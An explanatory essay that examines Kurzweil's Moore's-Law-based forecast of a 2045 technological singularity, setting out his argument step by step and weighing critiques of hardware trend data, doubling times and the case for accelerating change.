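# Predicting a technological singularity from Moore's Law: how the extrapolation works and why it is contested

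## The forecast and the steps it rests on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for present humans to follow. People who expect one are called singularitarians, and many also want to help bring it about. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts it will happen in 2045. His argument starts from the history of computing hardware. Its most famous evidence is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, at first every year and later about every two years.

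The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value goes to infinity, as one divided by *x* does when *x* approaches zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Since then, people have used the word for at least three different ideas.

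### Accelerating change, intelligence explosion, horizon

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history. He wrote that growth rates will stay finite, but that the change will look like a break to people living through the steep part of the curve. In his view, machine intelligence is one part of a general acceleration of change, and humans merge with their machines instead of falling behind them.

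The British statistician I. J. Good described a narrower idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this accelerating feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires one ultraintelligent machine, but it does not depend on how or when a machine reaches that level.

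Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a limit on what people can predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that computers, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology would produce greater-than-human intelligence. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", because people cannot anticipate minds that surpass their own. Kurzweil disagreed in 2001, arguing that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

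These ideas overlap but are not interchangeable, and Kurzweil distances himself from the idea of an explosion. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would lead to a sudden takeoff, Kurzweil said no, according to the machine-made transcripts on the page *Ray Kurzweil*. He expects exponential growth that eventually feels sudden. His 2001 essay does describe a feedback loop in which enhanced scientists redesign their own minds until they make a century of progress in an hour, but he expects this process to take decades.

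Only Kurzweil's argument has a hardware trend built into it. Good's loop and Vinge's horizon would still make sense if computing power stopped growing, but their dates would be harder to defend. Vinge based his forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" that computer hardware had followed, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the forecast could fail. If engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "wake up".

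### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Its doubling time is constant, and it never reaches infinity. A quantity that starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *d* years equals *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years. A doubling time of two years means growth of about 41 percent a year.

Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. This is convenient because the growth then appears as a straight line. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives log *N* = log *N*₀ + (*t*/*d*) × log 2, which is the equation of a straight line in *t*. The table shows the height of a quantity that doubles every two years on two charts, each ten centimetres tall.

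| Year | Quantity | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 8 | 16 | 0.16 cm | 4 cm |
| 12 | 64 | 0.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 16 | 256 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Shape | | Nearly flat, then a steep upward bend | Straight line |

On the ordinary axis, where the curve seems to bend depends on where the chart stops. If the chart ends at year 12 and the axis is stretched so that 64 fills the ten centimetres, the curve again lies nearly flat before rising steeply in the last few years. An exponential has no moment of takeoff, so people at any point on it could look back and see what Kurzweil described when he told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025 that humanity is "at the knee of the curve".

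### Kurzweil's argument, step by step

Kurzweil has made this argument many times, at greatest length in the books *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2001 essay already contains most of the reasoning, which has five steps.

1. Computing per dollar grows exponentially. Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, per thousand dollars of constant value. This is price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, and not the count of components that Moore's Law tracks. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

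2. This growth is one case of a general law. The Law of Accelerating Returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, technology included, speed up exponentially, because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and runs out. Another method then takes over. On his count integrated circuits were the fifth method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

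3. The curve passes the computing capacity of a brain. Taking 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second as that capacity, Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy one brain's worth around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049.

4. Software follows. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. The rest would come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and from neural networks that learn by reading. Once a machine matched a human it would go further, since machines are fast and can copy what they know to one another.

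5. Human-level AI therefore arrives by 2029, and the singularity in 2045. By then, Kurzweil says, people will have merged with AI and multiplied their own intelligence.

The economist John Quiggin reviewed the 2005 book when it came out, in a piece reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He took Moore's Law to be the key to the forecast and objected that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. The objection is sound, but step 2 is meant to answer it. Kurzweil agreed that Moore's Law would end, and in 2001 he predicted that it would do so by 2019 at the latest. A critic therefore has to show more than that transistors will stop shrinking. The past record of transistors isn't enough to support the forecast either, which also requires a successor technology to arrive each time, soon enough to leave no gap in the overall curve.

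Step 2 also comes with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself (d*W*/d*t* = *kW*), which is the definition of exponential growth. He next lets spending on computing, *N*, grow exponentially too. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kN*(*t*)*W*, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He calls this "double" exponential growth, and he fits a formula of that kind to his twentieth-century data:

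calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Under this formula, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049. The dates in step 3 depend on this speed-up continuing. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2028 instead of 2023, and that of all human brains in about 2068 instead of 2049.

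Kurzweil's conclusion follows from his premises in the model, but this does not establish that the premises are true. The most important premise is that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, with no allowance for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Kurzweil defended the same idea in a short statement of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), arguing that innovators try to improve things by multiples, so progress multiplies where others expect it to add up. This is a fair description of what engineers try to do, but whether they succeed at a constant rate is an empirical question.

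Given steps 1 and 2, step 3 is fairly robust. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ enormously, but on a curve this steep a tenfold error moves the date by only about three years. Step 4, unlike the others, has no curve. Kurzweil's essay gives no unit or price for the "software of intelligence", as it does for calculations per second, so he argues from a method he expects to work rather than from a trend. If step 4 fails, cheaper computing alone does not support the forecast.

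### Whether the dates have moved

Kurzweil has not changed his forecast of human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, traces 2045 to his 2005 book and notes that the 2024 sequel keeps both dates. He gave both again in Barcelona in March 2025, when he called 2045 "a conservative estimate". He repeated 2045 in a lecture that October, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Many experts now expect human-level AI before 2029, and in a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, Kurzweil jokes that he has turned from an optimist into a pessimist "without changing my prediction at all".

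The events he predicts have changed more than the dates. When an interviewer described his 2029 prediction as a machine passing the Turing test, which means passing for a person in conversation, he accepted that description. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay on his ideas, quotes him promising for the same year an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", a far higher bar. The essay also reports him predicting a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, whereas in 2025 he spoke of a millionfold increase. That thousandfold difference is large for a forecast that takes its authority from measurement, and it will make the forecast hard to score.

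Diamandis pressed Kurzweil on why the singularity would wait until 2045 if machines match people by 2029 and keep improving so quickly. Kurzweil replied that the singularity requires people to merge with AI, through brain interfaces he expects in the 2030s, so machines that outdo humans are not enough. The later date therefore depends on progress in medicine and neural engineering as well as in computing. A reader who cares only about machine intelligence could accept the 2029 forecast without needing the one for 2045.

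### Two kinds of linear projection

Kurzweil's standing complaint about other forecasters is that they think in straight lines. "People don't really think about exponential growth; they think about linear growth," he said in the October 2025 lecture. In the 2001 essay he named this habit the "intuitive linear view": people take the amount of change they saw last year and expect the same amount every year. He claimed instead that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2001. The sum behind that figure is easy to reconstruct. Credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, and the century comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. (Smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000. The unit, a "year of progress", is vaguer than either number.)

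But Kurzweil himself makes a second kind of linear projection. Fitting a straight line to data on a logarithmic scale and extending it also assumes that something stays constant, in this case the percentage growth. In an interview about the 2024 book with Science Friday, an American radio programme, he described the growth of computing as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". This fits poorly with the 2001 essay, where he stressed that the growth curved upwards on such a graph.

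Either assumption can lead to a large error, as the quantity in the table illustrates. At year 10 the value is 32, and it has risen by 8 a year since year 8. A forecaster who keeps adding 8 a year predicts 112 at year 20. If the value continues to double every two years, it reaches 1,024, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about nine. This is the mistake Kurzweil warns about. If the doubling time instead lengthens to four years at year 10, the value reaches only about 181. A forecaster who extended the straight line on logarithmic paper would have predicted 1,024, which is too high by a factor of nearly six.

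Kurzweil does have a good answer, which is that constant yearly additions never fitted the history of computing, whereas constant percentage growth, on his account, has fitted it for more than eighty years and through several kinds of hardware. A record that long is a reason to expect the next few years to resemble the last few. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of the next few decades, and it is no evidence about quantities that were never on the chart. The historian Michael Bess argues the point about decades in *Appendix L*. He carries Kurzweil's own shrinking intervals of progress forward, from fourteen years to seven and onwards, until the reasoning, in Bess's view, "veers into the absurd".

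The following sections examine each step. "What the hardware curves measure" covers the data in step 1. Three sections on step 2 cover whether Moore's Law is a law of nature, physical and economic limits, and the choice between exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves. The next section reviews the record of past trend forecasts, which bears on the dates in step 5. "From computing power to intelligence" then covers steps 3 and 4. "Extrapolating AI capability instead of chips" covers whether direct measurements of AI can replace the first four steps, and "What no trend can predict" returns to the inference from a rising curve to a rupture in history.

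## What the hardware curves measure

Singularitarians draw on three bodies of data, each wider in scope than the last: the number of components on a chip, the amount of computing a thousand dollars buys, and the pace of technological change as a whole. The three differ in what they measure, how fast that quantity grows and how good the data are, though popular accounts often call all three "Moore's Law".

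### Components on a chip

Gordon Moore made his first forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. He asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Components such as transistors and resistors share the cost of one piece of silicon and one package, so at first each added component lowers the average cost. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and past a certain number of components, the losses from defective chips outweigh the savings.

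In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

Moore drew his line through only five points, dated 1959 to 1964, in an internal paper that preceded the article, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His predicted 65,000 components is close to 2¹⁶, or sixteen doublings from a single component in 1959. He had seen about six of those doublings and was predicting ten more. His cost curves suggest a slightly slower pace. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) gives the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component as about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, which is a doubling every 15 or 16 months.

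Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revisited the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year, and he split the growth into its causes. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same space. Together these gave a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the chip on isolation and wiring.

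Moore thought that cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. The other two causes alone had produced 640-fold growth in sixteen years, or a doubling every 21 months, and he forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. This was a better kind of forecast than his 1965 one because he had asked which causes of the trend could continue.

Tuomi disputes how accurate the first forecast was. Moore's data point for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which Intel was about to release and soon withdrew. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. Tuomi also cites a 1996 history by Schaller that credits the chip with almost 65,000 components, which is possible if each bit takes several components. Intel's 8080 processor, from the same period, had 4,500 transistors. Moore had also changed what he was counting, from the chips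 with the cheapest components to the most complex chips available. In a chart he published in 1979, most chips fell below the line by a factor of ten to a thousand in complexity.

### How speed and price joined the law

The best-known version of Moore's Law has a doubling time of 18 months, a figure that appears in neither paper. Wikipedia (2015) attributes it to David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, who predicted that chip performance would double every 18 months because chips were gaining both more transistors and faster ones. Tuomi quotes Moore as telling an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years". But in an interview for Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore recalled of transistor counts that "for a while we were doubling every 18 months".

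The quantity that Moore's Law describes has changed along with the doubling period. According to Tuomi, writers in the 1980s applied the 18-month period to the number of transistors. By the early 1990s they applied it to processor power, and later in that decade to the computing power available at a fixed cost. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, because a processor with twice as many transistors may not run programs twice as fast, and a computer with a processor twice as fast may not cost the same. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

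The choice between 18 and 24 months may look like a quibble, but over forty years it makes a difference of about a hundredfold.

### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's own chart avoids some of this confusion because it tracks calculations per second per thousand dollars instead of components. This measure is more relevant to his argument, but it creates a harder measurement problem because the machines at the two ends of the chart did very different work. A mechanical calculator added columns of figures, while a personal computer also stores data, runs programs and drives a screen, which the chart does not measure.

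Tuomi found that "processing power" has no stable meaning even for microprocessors. The Intel 8088 averaged twelve clock cycles per instruction, while processors of 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per cycle. The industry also revised its standard speed tests several times and deliberately made the new versions incompatible with the old.

He then checked the popular versions of the law against the record. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. If counts had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. Measured against the two-year doubling Moore forecast in 1975, it fell only about 10 million short. Growth in between was uneven, however. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared,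 and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Much of the later catching up came from moving memory, which packs transistors more densely, onto the processor chip. One 1998 version of Intel's Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a few months later had 19 million. Mollick (2006) likewise thought the law's actual performance did not match the glowing descriptions of it.

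Speed also grew more slowly than the popular version of Moore's Law implies. The number of instructions Intel's processors could execute per second rose about tenfold in the first ten years and at a similar rate in the next ten, doubling roughly every three years.

To measure price, Tuomi used economists' quality-adjusted indexes, which count a computer as cheaper if it sells for the same price as last year's but has a faster processor. Economists use market data to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, then subtract the value of the improvements. Tuomi concluded that the price of computing had never halved every 18 months. But he made an arithmetic mistake in converting annual price falls into halving times, and correcting it weakens that conclusion.

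| Desktop and personal computers | Fall in price per year | Halving time in Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 (Berndt and colleagues) | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 (same) | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 (same) | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000 (Pakes) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

His figures are doubling times for something that *grows* by 18, 34, 41 or 17 percent a year, whereas a price that falls by 41 percent a year halves in sixteen months. By one of his own sources, therefore, personal computers in the late 1990s improved faster than the popular version of Moore's Law requires. By another, covering almost the same years, they improved at a little over a third of that rate. His finding that the rate changed from period to period and his complaint that economists did not agree on how to measure it both still hold after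 the correction.

### Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi

In *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*, posted on his website in 2003, Kurzweil replied that Moore was correcting an early error, not reporting a slowdown, when he changed the doubling time from one year to two. Moore's 1975 paper contradicts this. It says that doubling had been yearly so far and explains why the pace would drop. Tuomi's doubts about the 1975 memory chip don't support Kurzweil's reading either. Even if the chip had only 16,384 components, that is fourteen doublings in sixteen years, or one about every 14 months.

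His best point was a comparison of two computers he had used. In 1967 he worked at MIT on one that cost several million dollars and carried out a quarter of a million instructions per second. By 2003 he had bought one for $2,000 that carried out a billion per second. If "several million" means three million, a dollar bought about six million times as much computing in 2003 as in 1967, which is a doubling every 19 months. The comparison is strong evidence that progress was very fast, but Tuomi had never denied that, and two endpoints cannot show that the growth between them was steady.

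Kurzweil also argued that transistor counts are only one of several trends, since faster clocks and better designs multiply their effect. In *The Singularity Is Near* he listed the trends separately, with a doubling time of two years for transistors on Intel processors and 1.8 years for instructions per second. He thereby gave up the claim that transistor counts double every 18 months, but kept the claim about computing per dollar, which is the one that matters to his forecast.

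### An independent series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled a longer record, comparing performance over a century and a half, starting with people who did sums by hand. He found that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. He also found that prices fell markedly faster than official statistics showed. This supports Kurzweil, because Tuomi's price evidence came from indexes much like the official ones.

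But Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2 percent a year. He put the total gain since 1900 at a factor of one trillion to five trillion. If no more than a factor of ten came before 1940, efficiency must have improved by a factor of at least 100 billion over the next sixty years, which is 50 to 60 percent a year, or a doubling every 17 to 20 months.

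Kurzweil's formula matches these numbers fairly well for the age of electronic computers, giving average growth of 50 percent a year between 1940 and 2000. But it gives a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, which doesn't match them at all.

This disagreement about old calculating machines affects the forecast in two ways. First, Kurzweil's claim that a new technology always takes over in time rests on four handovers between five technologies. If fast growth began only with electronics, only two of these are clear cases, the handovers from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. Second, Kurzweil's 2001 formula has growth speeding up smoothly throughout the century, and his later dates depend on the speed-up continuing. A single jump in the 1940s followed by roughly steady growth would also look like acceleration when averaged over the century, but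 it would give no reason to expect further acceleration. Kurzweil's recent description of the trend, as a straight line on a logarithmic chart for more than eighty years, fits Nordhaus's findings better than the 2001 formula does.

### From computing to all of technology

The performance of chips and computers can be measured in units, but Kurzweil's broadest claim is about technology in general. His 2001 essay begins by asserting that the history of technology shows technological change to be exponential, and it presents the speed and cost-effectiveness of chips as examples. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of change at the then-current rate. Years of change can't be measured directly, so such claims need other support.

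Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, taken from fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time that passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Billions of years separate the earliest events, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

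Kurzweil used other people's lists to answer the complaint that he had picked the events to suit his case. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose own list of milestones is among the fifteen, objected that the sources are not independent. Writers on the history of life read one another and repeat the same standard events, so agreement among their lists is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifteen separate measurements would be.

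The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a deeper doubt in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He suggested that people and societies may give about the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past. They might recall about as many events from the last decade as from the whole century before it. Suppose a historian remembers five great events, from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the age of the event at its start, so the points form a perfect straight line on the chart, whatever the true pace of change was. A historian with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn the same line and found history accelerating towards 1500.

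Change may still have accelerated. Stone tools stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years, and forgetfulness is unlikely to explain that. But real acceleration and fading memory both produce a line like this, so we can't tell them apart from the chart alone.

### The grandmother and the blood test

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, denies that technical progress has accelerated at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compares his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, counts the information age and the contraceptive pill as the great changes of his lifetime. He also saw people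 walk on the moon, "with little to come of it". He attributes the sharp rise in productivity that some charts show after 1750 to capitalism, and argues that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress.

Nordmann chose the items in his comparison, so it has the same weakness as the milestone chart. One reader who commented on the essay agreed with him at first, then listed what had changed since about 1957, including pocket calculators, brain scans and container shipping. He changed his mind because the list was so long. Nordmann's argument is also about how much inventions matter to people, not how fast hardware improves. Both men could be right if each doubling of computing power changes daily life less than the one before.

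Economic statistics give Nordmann some support on that point. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* notes that US productivity grew about a hundred times more slowly than the number of transistors on Intel's processors between 1971 and 2000. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites Coyle and Mei's finding that labour productivity growth in the British information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, although no other sector grew faster. One would expect the effects of cheap computing to appear first in that sector.

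Nordmann's second argument is that, even if progress has accelerated, singularitarians extend Moore's Law beyond any limit that the chip industry itself expects, and then apply its curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the study of the mind. His main example is the brain-machine interface, a device that lets a person control a computer with brain signals. In 2002 users could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such devices would be as fast as speech. Nordmann answered that they had ignored the real limit, the intense concentration that users needed for every bit. To remove that limit, scientists would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes.

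The outcome was less one-sided than either party expected. Growth from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years is a doubling every 11 months. At that pace, the rate would have matched ordinary speech around 2013, since 150 words a minute at eight bits a letter is roughly 7,000 bits a minute. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Nature* that electrodes in the brain of a patient who had lost intelligible speech let her communicate at 62 words a minute, or about 3,000 bits a minute, leaving errors aside. The rate had kept growing, but since 2006 it had doubled only about every 33 months. The researchers decoded her attempts to speak, so she did not have to pick out letters one at a time, and this avoided much of the obstacle that Nordmann described.

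Nordmann's other example is the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Visionaries predicted that such devices would follow a second Moore's Law and transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann objects that this "extrapolates an extrapolation", because it extends the chip trend into the future and then assumes that another field will follow the same curve. He argues that more measurements will not improve diagnoses unless physiology and pathology also advance, and that doctors already have more data than they can use. This is his strongest point, because even if Moore's Law were certain to continue, it would not be evidence about a field whose progress depends on something else.

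### Growth outside electronics

Nordmann argued from examples, while the energy researcher Vaclav Smil gave rates of improvement in *Moore's Curse*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. The "curse" is the expectation, encouraged by electronics, that every technology will improve as fast as chips. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from his rates.

| Technology and period | Change per year | Time to double |
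|---|---|---|
| US corn yields, since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators, 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps, 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars, 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel, 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel, 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years (to halve) |

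Travel speed is the most instructive case, rising from 35 kilometres an hour for ocean liners in 1900 to 885 for the Boeing 707 in 1958. A forecaster in 1958 who assumed the same growth rate would have expected airliners to fly at more than 30,000 kilometres an hour by now. They fly only slightly faster than the 707 did. Smil gives Moore's Law a doubling time of 18 months and a growth rate of 46 percent a year, but doubling every 18 months is growth of 59 percent a year; 46 percent is the rate under continuous compounding. The error doesn't affect his point, since most of the rates he lists are between 1.5 and 3 percent.

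Kurzweil's defenders reply to both critics that the Law of Accelerating Returns applies to information technologies, not to things like corn yields. Much of what Kurzweil has written since 2005 is consistent with this narrower claim, and there is good evidence for it from outside computing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 less than twenty years later, a faster decline than Moore's Law would predict.

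However, the answer does not accurately describe his earlier texts. The 2001 essay is about technological change in general. At Edge, he said that technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, before turning to computation as a specific case. The milestone chart runs from the early universe to the personal computer, and most of its events have nothing to do with information technology in the ordinary sense.

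Kurzweil's hardware curves cover only part of his forecast, because the 2045 date depends on people merging with machines, and therefore on medicine. He expects medicine to speed up as it becomes an information technology, as genetics did when sequencing became cheap. But reading a genome is the part of medicine that most resembles computing. Testing a treatment on patients still takes years, and the hardware curves don't measure how fast that testing improves.

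## Whether Moore's Law is a law of nature

Kurzweil calls the steady improvement of computing a law and extends it to 2045. Whether this is justified depends on what kept the improvement steady and whether those causes will last until then.

### Laws and accidents

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between a law of nature and a mere regularity with two spheres. No solid sphere of gold is a mile wide, and no solid sphere of uranium-235 is either. Both statements are probably true everywhere in the universe. But the gold statement is true only because nothing has ever brought that much gold together, whereas a sphere of uranium-235 would explode long before it reached that size. Only the uranium statement supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried to build the sphere.

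A law of nature holds regardless of what people believe or spend, even under conditions that have never occurred. If Moore's Law were a law of nature, the number of components on a chip would have doubled just as fast even if the industry had halved its research budget in 1980 or nobody had plotted the trend.

In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled a regularity in the chip industry that turned out to be accidental. In 1975 he pointed out that silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips themselves. If that trend had continued, wafers would have been 57 inches across by 2000, but they were still only about 12 inches across when he wrote in 2006. Moore said he had made some of his extrapolations just to show how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials.

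The component count also depended on chance. The memory chip that Moore plotted for 1975 was a charge-coupled device, a type that packs components as tightly as possible, and Intel soon withdrew it. Moore expected larger versions to keep the count doubling every year until about 1980. But alpha particles from the chips' packaging could erase the data, and the doubling time lengthened immediately instead of five years later.

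Moore's Law is not a law of nature in the strict sense, and few people claim it is. People disagree about what else could have kept the trend so regular. The main proposed explanations are something built into technology itself, a plan the industry carried out, the physics of small transistors, and the savings that come with producing more.

### The case that the trend is built in

In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that the trend comes from the technology itself. He starts with the US Air Force, which in 1953 plotted every speed record since the Wright brothers and extended the curve. The extended curve showed machines reaching orbital speed within four years, although nobody yet knew how to build one that fast. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, in line with that projection.

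Kelly's best argument is that some exponential trends were under way before anyone noticed them, so people's belief in them can't have steered them at first. The density of magnetic disks began growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone named the trend Kryder's Law, after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing an exponential fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for one. Kelly also cites Kurzweil's chart, which runs back to 1900 through five kinds of hardware, most of them older than any industry plan.

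Disk drives and sequencing machines contain chips, so these trends might all result from Moore's Law. Kelly asked the people who knew the data whether they did. Kryder replied that disks and chips rely on different physics, and that disks could keep improving even if chips stopped. Carlson attributed most of the fall in sequencing costs to new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions at once. But Andrew Odlyzko, who studies the growth of the internet, found it hard to imagine optical or wireless communication improving for long without denser transistors.

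Kelly also points out that products of the same industry improve at different rates. Processor power doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16, so over twenty years memory density would grow about twelve times as much as processor power. The two products had the same investors and much the same engineers, so he concludes that the difference must come from the technologies themselves. He suggests that all his examples improve by getting smaller. Chip makers need less energy and material as they shrink their products, whereas makers of aeroplanes and skyscrapers need more for every increase in size.

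The case has weaknesses. Kelly went looking for exponential trends, so finding several isn't surprising, and he grants that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady. The speed curve he starts with flattened soon afterwards, and no crew has travelled much faster than the Apollo astronauts in 1969. Nordhaus also found little improvement in computing before the Second World War, which weakens the evidence from Kurzweil's chart.

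The argument from timing survives these objections, but it shows only that a trend can begin without anyone planning it, not that the trend would have kept the same pace. Some of the best evidence on pace comes from the same essay. According to Kelly, IBM owned the patents and set the rate of improvement in disk density at about 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991, which kept its profits high. Then competitors with smaller disks began improving faster, and IBM ordered its engineers to achieve 60 percent a year. By the late 1990s growth had passed 100 percent. At 25 percent a year, density grows about ninefold in a decade, and at 60 percent it grows 110-fold. Progress in telecommunications also sped up when the United States deregulated the industry around 1993. The cost of moving data went from halving every 79 months to halving every 12.

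Kelly concludes that progress in computing is inevitable but its rate is not, and that on another planet computing power might double every month or every decade. Kurzweil's dates depend on the rate, so even if Kelly is right, his argument doesn't support predicting a singularity in 2045.

### The industry's plan

Moore and Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who popularised the name "Moore's Law", both thought the trend was a human achievement. In Courtland's *Q&A*, a 2015 IEEE Spectrum interview, Mead said he always had to explain that it was a law of "the way that humans are", not a law of physics. Engineers put in the effort only if they believe it will succeed, and their effort makes the belief come true. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying he became more relaxed about the name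 once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association acted on this belief by publishing a road map to coordinate suppliers. It set out what performance each part of the chip-making process would need and by when. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, masks and light-sensitive coatings, which come from different companies. A supplier whose coating is ready two years early has no customers for it, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. Karpf (2023), in *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law*, reports a similar account by the historian Cyrus Mody, who treats the law as "more an engine than a camera", meaning that it drove progress more than it recorded it. Chip makers could risk money on new factories because they knew what computer makers would want, when, and at what price.

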